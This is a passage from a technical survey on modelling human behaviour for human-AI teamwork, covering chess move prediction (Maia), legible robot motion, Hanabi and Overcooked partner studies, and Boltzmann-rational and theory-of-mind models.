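People also change during the task. The players in the four-in-a-row studies planned deeper and overlooked less as they gained experience. Designers usually freeze a trained policy before people interact with it, so an agent that fits a person well in the first game may fit them less well by the hundredth.

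### Chess as a measure of the gap

Chess suits this comparison because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which a program can play well without sharing anyone's conventions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often programs pick the move that a person made. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Each band supplied about 500,000 test positions. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

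Weakening chess engines didn't make them play like weaker people. Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches ahead, matched people's moves 33 to 41% of the time, depending on how deep it searched and which players it was predicting. Leela, which learns from self-play, reached 46% at best. Limiting Stockfish's search weakens its play, but every version still matched strong players better than weak ones. An intermediate version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

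Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela, but it learned to predict the next human move instead of the best one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. The versions correctly predicted between 46% and almost 53% of human moves, and each did best on players near its own band. Adding even a small tree search to Maia reduced its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

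Later models replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as input. Monroe and colleagues compared several generations of models on 884,049 positions from blitz games. One of these models, Allie, predicts how long a person would think and searches longer when the predicted time is longer.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | 51.6% |
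| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Allie's search added only 0.2 points to its accuracy. Other work looks at circumstances that the board doesn't show. *Otter* (2026) gives its network the remaining clock time and the last 20 moves, and *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tests predictions separately for players with less than 5% of their time left.

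Calculation does seem to matter for the best players. In Carlson's system, Maia-3 proposes 16 plausible moves, Stockfish analyses them, and a small network learns how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by people rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, and training the same system without Stockfish's analysis showed that most of the gain came from the analysis. This group has only 105 players, after Carlson removed the many accounts that belonged to bots or had broken the site's rules. Between 2500 and 2800 the system barely improved on Maia-3, but most positions in that range came without engine analysis, so we can't tell from them whether calculation matters at that level.

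### Worse at the task, or different?

These results bear on two separate claims, that people are worse than the program and that they differ from it in predictable ways. Stockfish's results support the first claim. Its deepest version matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100, as expected if stronger players find the best move more often.

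If people differed from a strong engine only by making random errors, no model could predict their moves better than the engine. For a player who finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the best prediction is always the engine's move, which is right 40% of the time. The engine's move is also the best prediction for a Boltzmann-rational player with accurate values, because the best action is the most likely one at any positive $\beta$. But the version of Maia for 1100-rated players matched 50.8% of the moves of players one band higher, while the deepest Stockfish matched between 36 and 41%. People's departures from the engine's choice must therefore contain a pattern that a network can learn.

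Some of those departures aren't mistakes. Many positions offer several good moves, and even the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions. But Maia seems to have learned more than which good moves people prefer. Its lead over Leela in predicting human moves was about as large in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several, and it predicted blunders better too. Van Opheusden and colleagues found something similar in four-in-a-row, where their model predicted people's moves better than a model that chose at random among the correct moves.

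Even Maia-3 fails to predict about 43% of human chess moves. No model could eliminate all of this error, because the same person may choose differently in the same position on another day. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* used networks trained on a very large set of four-in-a-row games to estimate how predictable people's moves are, so that researchers can distinguish flaws in their model from inconsistency in the player's choices.

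## What the mismatch does to predictability and joint work

Two cooks sharing a kitchen each have to guess what the other will do next. Suppose the pot needs one more onion and someone must also fetch a dish. A cook who guesses the partner's next job correctly 90% of the time, and takes the other job, duplicates work 10% of the time. If the partner's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, this rises to 50%. In Overcooked, if both cooks bring onions, the pot has no room for the second one, and the cook holding it must put it down before picking up a dish.

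Wrong guesses about movement also waste time. When two cooks try to step onto the same square, neither moves, and a person who keeps getting blocked may start waiting for the agent to pass. In Hanabi, the team can lose a card when a player misreads a hint.

People can limit these losses by giving way to the agent, as they did in the *Coordination Ring* kitchen, or by doing most of the job themselves. The team's score may then recover, but we can't tell from the score whether the person or the agent adapted.

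### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, define two properties that help a person work beside a robot. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, which is predictable but may be hard for others to read, and they write more carefully in a note for someone else.

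Let $\xi$ be the path of a robot's hand from a start $S$ to a goal $G$, and let $C[\xi]$ be the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. The probability of a path given the goal is then

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

This is the same Boltzmann rule, applied to whole paths, with a cost in place of a value. The path with the lowest cost is the most predictable. But $C$ describes what the observer expects, which may differ from the reward used in training.

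Once the hand has reached some point $Q$ on the way, the observer can work backwards from the movement to the goal with Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand. The other factor depends on all the ways in which the hand could go on to reach $G$. Counting only the cheapest way gives a simpler approximation:

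$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\left(C^*_{S \to G} - C^*_{Q \to G}\right)$$

where $C^*$ is the lowest possible cost between two points. A goal becomes more probable as the movement reduces the cost of reaching it. The cost of the path so far cancels out, because it is the same for every goal.

The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$:

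$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T f(t)\,P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start and falls to zero at time $T$, when the movement ends, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early.

The two properties conflict when possible goals lie close together. Suppose two cups stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The observer considers both equally likely, and each centimetre of movement costs 1. The robot wants the right-hand cup and can go straight there or first swing out to the right. After the hand has moved 15 cm forward, the simplified formula gives these results:

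| Path to the right-hand cup | Total length | Probability given to the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60.8 cm | 75% |
| Through a point 8 cm to the right | 62.0 cm | 97% |
| Through a point 20 cm to the right | 71.1 cm | over 99.9% |

The small swing makes the goal much clearer, but an observer who already knows the goal would consider the straight path 3.4 times as probable as the swing. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa confirmed in experiments with novice users that predictability and legibility can conflict.

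The large swing in the bottom row looks ideal only because the formula doesn't account for how strange the path has been so far. A real observer might start to wonder whether the robot is reaching for either cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Novice users could infer the robot's goal more easily when the exaggeration stayed within this limit, but beyond it they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. In some later experiments, straight movements conveyed the goal better than even moderate curves.

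*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and that people trusted the robot more and felt more comfortable with it.

Ordinary self-play gives an agent little reason to make its movements easy for people to read. The agent trains with a copy of itself that learns what each movement leads to, so a detour that would help a person see where the agent is heading only makes the path longer.

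### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

The same problem arises with hints, which a teammate has to interpret. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents as partners for people. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. The other agent learned with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, which discourages conventions based on arbitrary labels such as colour names. The Other-Play agent averages 24.1 points with a copy of itself and 22.5 with separately trained agents, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it than with SmartBot and to prefer it.

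Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent after a practice game. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the agent after each game and to compare the two agents at the end.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71). In the final comparison, however, people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and preferred to play with. Opinions split only on mental workload. After individual games, experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than SmartBot for teamwork and comfort, while novices rated the two about the same. The evidence on trust is less consistent, because ratings of the statement "I do not trust the agent", collected after every game, showed no significant effect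 of agent or experience.

The study had 29 participants and scores depend partly on luck, so it could have missed a moderate difference in performance. But lower scores don't seem to explain the dislike of Other-Play. Three people reached 24 points with it, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

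The score counts the cards played, while the ratings also reflect what it was like to play with the agent. One player complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported a low workload with this agent because they had given up on working as a team. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that another participant found SmartBot dumb but workable, and felt that the learned agent understood the rules but didn't play like part of a team.

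Siu and colleagues attribute some of this to Other-Play's assumption that an agent's partners will have been trained with the same aim. People, however, usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Other-Play also doesn't remove every private convention. For example, some of its agents use colour hints to tell a partner to discard their fifth card.

Experts may have been harsher because they rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner makes unfamiliar moves. Siu and colleagues point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot, but this is weak support for the explanation because the correlations were similar (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play).

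A larger experiment has since revised this account. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play four games with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight. Players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's teamwork rating was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

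Obvious mistakes seem to have affected people's opinions of the agents. Of the button presses that came after an agent played a card, 43% followed a card that the agent could have identified as unplayable. Agents that more often discarded a card they could identify as playable also received lower ratings. The researchers estimate that one more such discard per hundred moves is associated with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale. However, apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves when playing with other agents, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

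Siu and colleagues also note that a move whose benefit comes much later may seem irrational at the time and damage trust.

Some of the best-rated agents in the larger study were trained with *off-belief learning*, which can teach an agent to interpret moves without assuming any conventions. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general. SmartBot and Other-Play also received similar teamwork ratings in the larger study. Two thirds of the 2021 participants rated themselves as experienced, while the later study recruited mostly from a general subject pool, which may explain why the preference for SmartBot was weaker.

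### One Overcooked policy at two speeds

An agent may be hard to work with just because it acts too fast. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds of Overcooked-AI with a self-play agent. In the first study (91 people), the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second (85 people), the same policy paused between actions, with pause lengths drawn from the play of 62 human-only teams.

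The researchers divided the average number of soups that the mixed teams delivered by the average for the better of the human pairs and the agent pairs. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixed teams delivered more soups than either kind of pair. The ratio was 0.13 at the agent's native speed and 0.75 at human pace.

Much of this increase could come from the comparison groups. At native speed, pairs of agents delivered more soups than pairs of people, but at human pace they did no better than people. The mixed teams in the second study were therefore compared with a much lower standard, so the figures don't mean that people delivered almost six times as many soups with the slower agent. In both studies, mixed teams delivered significantly fewer soups than pairs of people.

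The division of work changed more clearly. At native speed the agent did less than the person at every stage, including placing onions, plating soup and delivering it. At human pace the agent contributed more to placing onions than to the other jobs, and people did more of the plating. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

The faster agent did less, perhaps because of how it was trained. Roessling and colleagues point out that it had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. If an agent acts ten times for every human action, the person stands still for nine steps out of ten, which a trained copy of the agent would hardly ever do. The agent's training may not have given it a useful response to such situations, so the person has to do the work.

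Both studies used the same policy, so the agent had the same skills and conventions and would respond to a given situation in the same way. Timing is therefore the likely cause of the change, although each study recruited its own participants, so differences between the groups could have contributed. Slowing the agent down makes it easier for people to follow and also puts it in situations closer to those in its training, and the design can't separate these two effects. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents with partners of many different speeds.

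The mixed teams were still about 25% behind after the agent was slowed to match the pace. Conventions learned in self-play are a plausible reason, since slowing the agent did not remove them.

### When a weaker chess engine is the better partner

A good partner sometimes has to choose an action that would be second best if it worked alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) measured this in chess by putting a strong engine and a weaker one on the same side. The weaker engine was usually the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing side paired Leela, a strong self-play engine, with another copy of Maia.

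They used two formats. In *Stochastic Tag Team*, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In *Hand and Brain*, the stronger engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses which knight to move and where. People also play this variant, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better.

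For example, suppose a player in the tag-team format is choosing between two moves. Move A gives a 70% chance of winning if Leela makes the team's next move, but only 30% if Maia does, because the position requires a difficult follow-up. Move B gives 62% with Leela and 58% with Maia. If Leela were making every move, A would be the better choice. But if a coin toss decides who moves next, A gives a 50% chance of winning on average and B gives 60%, so B is the better choice.

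Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent that take the weaker partner into account:

- The *tree agent* adds a search to Maia, so it looks ahead using Maia's own estimates of which moves are likely and how good the positions are.
- The *expector* simulates the next two turns in the tag-team format, one for each side, under all four possible results of the coin tosses. It picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In Hand and Brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
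- The *attuned agent* starts from Leela and continues training on games in which Leela and Maia play as a team.

Counting a draw as half a win, all three agents beat the teams led by Leela in both formats. The expector scored highest in the tag-team format (66.5%), and the tree agent scored highest in Hand and Brain (60%). In ordinary chess against Leela, the tree agent scored only 0.5%, the expector 14%, and the tag-team version of the attuned agent 12.5%. Being weaker than Leela was not an advantage in itself, however, since a team in which Maia made all the decisions scored 40% against Leela's team in Hand and Brain.

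In the tag-team games, the expector played weaker moves than Leela, but its Maia partner played better than Leela's did. The expector's own moves reduced its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's moves reduced that chance by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

Some of this gap comes from leading the opposing Maia into mistakes, which is a different skill from helping a partner. The expector did both. The attuned agent showed no immediate benefit to its partner in the tag-team format. In Hand and Brain, the tree agent's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse but led the opponents into larger errors. This advantage would disappear in a game without opponents, such as Overcooked, so the win rates overstate how much these agents would help a partner there.

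Hamade and colleagues did not test the agents with people, but they did pair them with weaker partners other than the ones they were designed for. Agents designed for Maia 1900 also worked well with Maia 1100, but agents designed for Maia 1100 did not always work well with Maia 1900. The researchers suspect that agents designed for Maia 1100 take more risks to set traps, which backfire when Maia 1900 doesn't fall for them.

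They also paired the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, although it planned its moves with only the standard version of Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23 models. A rough model of the partner was often good enough, as long as the partner made similar kinds of mistakes. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, agents trained with Maia lost. Agents trained with the weakened Stockfish also lost when they played with Maia.

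## Theory-of-mind models of human behaviour

A *theory-of-mind model* explains and predicts a person's behaviour from their goals, beliefs and way of planning. Maia learned to predict human chess moves from millions of recorded games, but few tasks have that much data, and an agent that enters a new kitchen may have no records of anyone cooking there. A theory-of-mind model makes up for missing records with assumptions about why people act. If a cook walks past the onions toward the dishes, the model infers that the cook wants a dish and predicts that the next step will also be toward the dishes.

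### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it. *Inverse planning* starts from the actions and works back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. The observer assumes that the other person plans roughly rationally, works out how probable each observed action would be under every possible goal $G$, and applies Bayes' rule:

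$$P(G \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(G)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, G), \qquad P(a \mid s, G) \propto \exp(\beta Q_G(s,a))$$

Here $Q_G(s,a)$ is the value of an action to someone who wants $G$, and the second formula is the Boltzmann-rational model. Dragan and colleagues' legibility score applies the same reasoning, with the same prior $P(G)$, to the path of a robot's hand.

Suppose a cook stands between the dishes on the left and the onions on the right, and can step either way. Stepping left is worth 2 more than stepping right if the cook wants a dish, and 2 less if the cook wants an onion. The observer considers both goals equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the cook steps left 88% of the time when the goal is a dish and 12% of the time when it is an onion, so one step to the left raises the probability of the dish goal from 0.5 to 0.88. If the values stay the same, a second step left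 again multiplies the odds of the dish goal by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| | Dish goal after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.62 | 0.73 |

A lower $\beta$ makes the observer more cautious, because the step is more likely to be a mistake. The observer can also predict the next step by averaging over the goals. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that the cook steps left again is $0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12$, or about 79%.

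To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, people rated B less likely than when the wall was solid. The alien's path was the same in both cases, so people must have taken into account the shorter route it could have taken.

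A version of the model in which the alien never changes its goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's average ratings. Allowing occasional changes of goal raised this to 0.97. A simple rule that uses only the alien's latest movement reached 0.96, because that movement was enough to judge the goal in most of the mazes. The rule failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous and an earlier detour was informative. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw more of the path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The version with changing goals reached a correlation of 0.95, the simple rule 0.91 and the version with a fixed goal only 0.57.

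These experiments measured how people interpret movement. The researchers designed the aliens' paths themselves, so the results don't show whether people actually move the way the model assumes. An agent that uses inverse planning to interpret a person relies on that assumption.

### Where the Boltzmann-rational model fails

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a 2026 paper on learning from human feedback, still calls the Boltzmann-rational model the standard model of human decision-making. But the right $\beta$ can differ even between similar tasks. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, the best version of the model fitted people's ratings most closely at $\beta = 2$ in the first experiment and at $\beta = 0.5$ in the second. The instructions for the second experiment said scientists weren't sure how the aliens chose where to go, which may have led people to expect more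 erratic movement.

Setting $\beta$ too high is usually worse than setting it too low. Suppose the cook in the example has a true $\beta$ of 0.25 and wants an onion. They will still step toward the dishes 38% of the time, and an observer who sees such a step and assumes $\beta = 1$ will be 88% sure that the cook wants a dish. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in simulations that overestimating $\beta$ harmed the inferred rewards more than underestimating it did. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

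*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a theoretical counterargument, showing that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in $\beta$. An observer who knows the person's policy exactly but assumes the wrong $\beta$ gets only the scale of the rewards wrong, because $\beta$ only has meaning relative to that scale. This doesn't help the observer in the kitchen, who fixed the values in advance and saw only one step.

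The same paper finds no such tolerance for errors in the discount factor, however small, or in the observer's model of how actions change the world. This is a problem because people differ in how far they look ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a much better one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's simulations, such misreadings hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the observer knew which kind of irrationality to expect, the irrationality sometimes made the person's preferences easier to infer.

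Small errors in the human model can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs a hypothetical person who overrates one tiny range of actions but otherwise fits the model. An observer who sees a single action in that range infers a reward parameter that is about as wrong as possible. This example is adversarial, and ordinary human errors need not be as damaging.

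Another problem appears when the model assigns probabilities to whole routes. *LESS is More* (2020) considers two equally good ways to reach a goal, one on the left and one on the right, which the model gives a probability of 0.5 each. If two more routes are added on the right, nearly identical to the existing one, each of the four gets 0.25. The predicted chance of going left falls by half, although nothing important has changed.

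Grids contain many such near-duplicates. A cook who has to move three squares across and three up over open floor has 20 shortest routes. If one corridor of the same length also leads there, the model gives the cook a 95% chance (20 out of 21) of crossing the open floor. *LESS is More* proposes a correction for similar options. Applying the formula to single steps, each valued by its best continuation, also avoids the problem here, because extra routes don't raise the value of the best one.

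Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so a person can be careful in some situations and careless in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies $\beta$ with the expected reliability of each judgment when people compare a language model's outputs. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, the best action is still the most likely one in both models. If a cook always takes the longer way around the counter, the shorter way will still have the higher predicted probability.

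### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace this failure to the assumption that errors are independent. In their example, an observer who already knows what a person values watches them walk to work. Route B is the shortest of several routes, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann-rational model still confidently predicts B for the fifth day, because it assumes that earlier actions carry no information about the next one, given the current situation. But people tend to repeat their choices, whether from habit, a consistent bias or limited time to think.

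Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential formula to policies instead of actions or routes:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

In this model, each person follows one fixed policy, and policies with a higher expected return $J(\pi)$ are more probable. Each observed action updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the model can learn a person's habits during a single game.

A simplified version of the walk to work shows the difference. Suppose route B is worth 1 more than route A per day, $\beta = 2$, and only three policies are possible: always A, always B, or a coin toss each morning. If $J$ is the average daily reward, the policies start with probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%, respectively. Four days on route A rule out "always B" and make the coin-toss policy unlikely, since it produces four As in a row with probability 1/16. The chance of route A on the fifth day is then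 93%. The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model gives 12%, as it did on the first day.

Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that receives the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, which stays the same for a whole game. Each list makes the network follow a different policy. Training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that maximise

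$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q_\theta}\left[\beta J(\pi)\right] + H(q_\theta)$$

where $q_\theta$ is the distribution of policies that the network produces and $H$ measures their variety. (A second network estimates the variety, which is too hard to compute directly.) The method also assumes that most people usually do the same thing in the same situation, and weakening this assumption made its predictions of human play worse.

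The researchers then drew 50,000 policies, had each one play a game, and trained a sequence model to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. None of this needs human data if the designers know the reward function.

They tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens, *Cramped Room*, *Coordination Ring* and *Forced Coordination*. A self-play policy and the Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a behaviour-cloned model, even though the cloned model had been trained on recordings of people in the same kitchens.

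The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boltzmann-rational model. Most human actions in these games are "stay", so a model can score well just by predicting that people will do nothing. The game takes a step about every 0.15 seconds, which is probably too fast for a person to act each time. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann-rational model became a better predictor. It still did worse than the other two, and the policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than the cloned model.

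Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model as a partner for training a cooperative agent. In all three kitchens, agents trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational model and nearly as well as those trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. However, the final test used a human proxy instead of people. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the policy distribution was designed to learn from those actions. The researchers suspect that agents with memory were harder to train.

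### When the partner is also reasoning

A person who shares a kitchen with an agent is also predicting the agent, so a good prediction of the person may have to include their prediction of the agent, and so on. *Level-k* models stop this regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

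Reasoning at a higher level doesn't necessarily improve coordination. In the earlier example, two cooks need one more onion and a dish. If a level-0 cook always fetches the onion, a level-1 cook fetches the dish, a level-2 cook the onion and a level-3 cook the dish. Two level-1 cooks will both fetch a dish, and so will two level-3 cooks. Coordination depends on whether each cook has the right idea of the other's level.

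Inverse planning can also be used to infer goals that concern other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how an observer infers that one agent is helping or hindering another, for example in getting up a hill. The same push can help or hinder, depending on where the other agent wants to go.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, use inverse planning to divide up work. Their kitchens have recipes made of sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting chopped lettuce on a plate. The cooks can't communicate. In the algorithm, *Bayesian Delegation*, each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks:

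1. The agent lists the allocations. For two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four, including the two in which both cooks work on the same thing.
2. It rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet and gives a higher starting probability to allocations that the cooks can finish quickly.
3. After every time step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The likelihood of an allocation is proportional to $\prod_i \exp(\beta Q_{T_i}(s, a_i))$, where $T_i$ is the sub-task that the allocation gives to cook $i$. An allocation gains probability if the cooks' movements make sense for it.
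4. It picks the most probable allocation and plans its next move for its own sub-task.

The agent resets the starting probabilities whenever the cooks finish a sub-task or a new one becomes available. It judges its own past actions as an outsider would, ignoring what it had intended. Two copies of the agent therefore have the same evidence and tend to settle on the same allocation of sub-tasks.

An agent plans its moves according to how the sub-tasks are allocated. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, the agent predicts its partner's moves with a level-0 model, which assumes the partner works as if everyone else stood still, and then computes a level-1 response that keeps out of the way. If they share a sub-task, the agent imagines one planner controlling both cooks and carries out its own part of the plan. This joint planning lets the agents discover that one of them can pass food over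 a counter to the other.

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchens and recipes. "Uniform priors" starts with equal probabilities for all allocations, and "fixed beliefs" never updates them. "Divide and conquer" never lets two cooks share a sub-task. "Greedy" takes whichever sub-task it can finish fastest and ignores its partner. The table gives the average number of time steps needed to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100.

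| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Good starting probabilities account for most of the agent's advantage over the "uniform priors" and "fixed beliefs" agents. Two copies need 15 more steps without good starting probabilities, but only about 2 more without updating their beliefs. Updating helps more with three cooks, and when two cooks have to work together on a salad that can be assembled in several orders. In the salad task, agents that don't update sometimes get stuck, each holding something and waiting for the other to put theirs down.

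With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation was ahead of "uniform priors" by only 0.6 steps, which is less than the standard error of either average. The partners were also all variations on the same planner and knew the same list of sub-tasks, while a person might divide the job differently.

In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two agents cooking and rated which sub-task each was doing. Their ratings agreed more closely with Bayesian Delegation than with any other agent. But the participants only watched, as in Baker and colleagues' mazes. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can't tell when it has finished its part of a shared sub-task, so it doesn't move on after passing the lettuce across.

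### Structured and learned models on the road

A neural network can learn to predict people without assuming that they have goals. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, compares this approach with theory-of-mind models, which do assume goals, in a simulated driving task. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with a simulated human driver behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by moving left in front of the other driver, who will slow down to make room. To plan this, it has to predict how the driver will react to its movement.

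The researchers compared three methods:

- The *theory-of-mind* method assumes that the driver maximises a reward with known ingredients, such as making progress and keeping away from other cars, and learns how much each one matters. To avoid the regress, it also assumes that the driver already knows the robot's plan.
- The *black-box* method trains a neural network to predict the driver's plan directly.
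- The *model-free* method learns how the robot should drive by trial and error, with no model of the driver.

The theory-of-mind and black-box models first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road. The theory-of-mind model already did better with this data. It included the assumption that drivers avoid collisions, so it could predict that the driver would slow down for a car merging in front. The black-box network had no examples of the driver reacting to anything, so the robot using it waited for the driver to pass.

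More data did not necessarily improve the black-box method. Data from a robot driving at constant speed nearby did not help. Neither did data the robot collected itself, because the robot never tried to merge in front of the driver and so never saw how the driver would respond. The black-box method matched the theory-of-mind method only when the researchers added data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free method needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

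These tests favoured the theory-of-mind method because its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues then made the assumptions wrong in eight ways. For example, one driver had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and a third aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind method still did better with little data. With enough data, the black-box method matched it in most cases but did not surpass it.

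The theory-of-mind method did well because two errors partly cancelled out, not because its predictions were accurate. It expected the aggressive driver to slow down more than they did, so the robot merged in front. The robot's planner looked only five steps ahead and would otherwise have missed the long-term benefit of merging. Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box method to perform better in general if it gets enough of the right data.

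The choice of task also matters. In an earlier version of the study, by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, the robot approached a driver from behind to get them to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, because the driver moved aside in those too, so the researchers replaced the task. The drivers in the new study were also all simulated, so it can't show how wrong such assumptions are about real people.

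### Learning a theory of mind from data

A network can also learn to recognise what kind of agent it is watching. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced ToMnet, which observes many artificial agents in simple grid worlds. It learns to summarise a new agent's past behaviour as a short numerical description, which it uses to predict the agent's next actions. The researchers report that ToMnet passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which an observer must predict that someone will look for an object where they last saw it, although it has since moved. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds that ToMnet generalised well to a new kind of agent. But ToMnet learned from artificial agents, and neither result shows that it can predict people.

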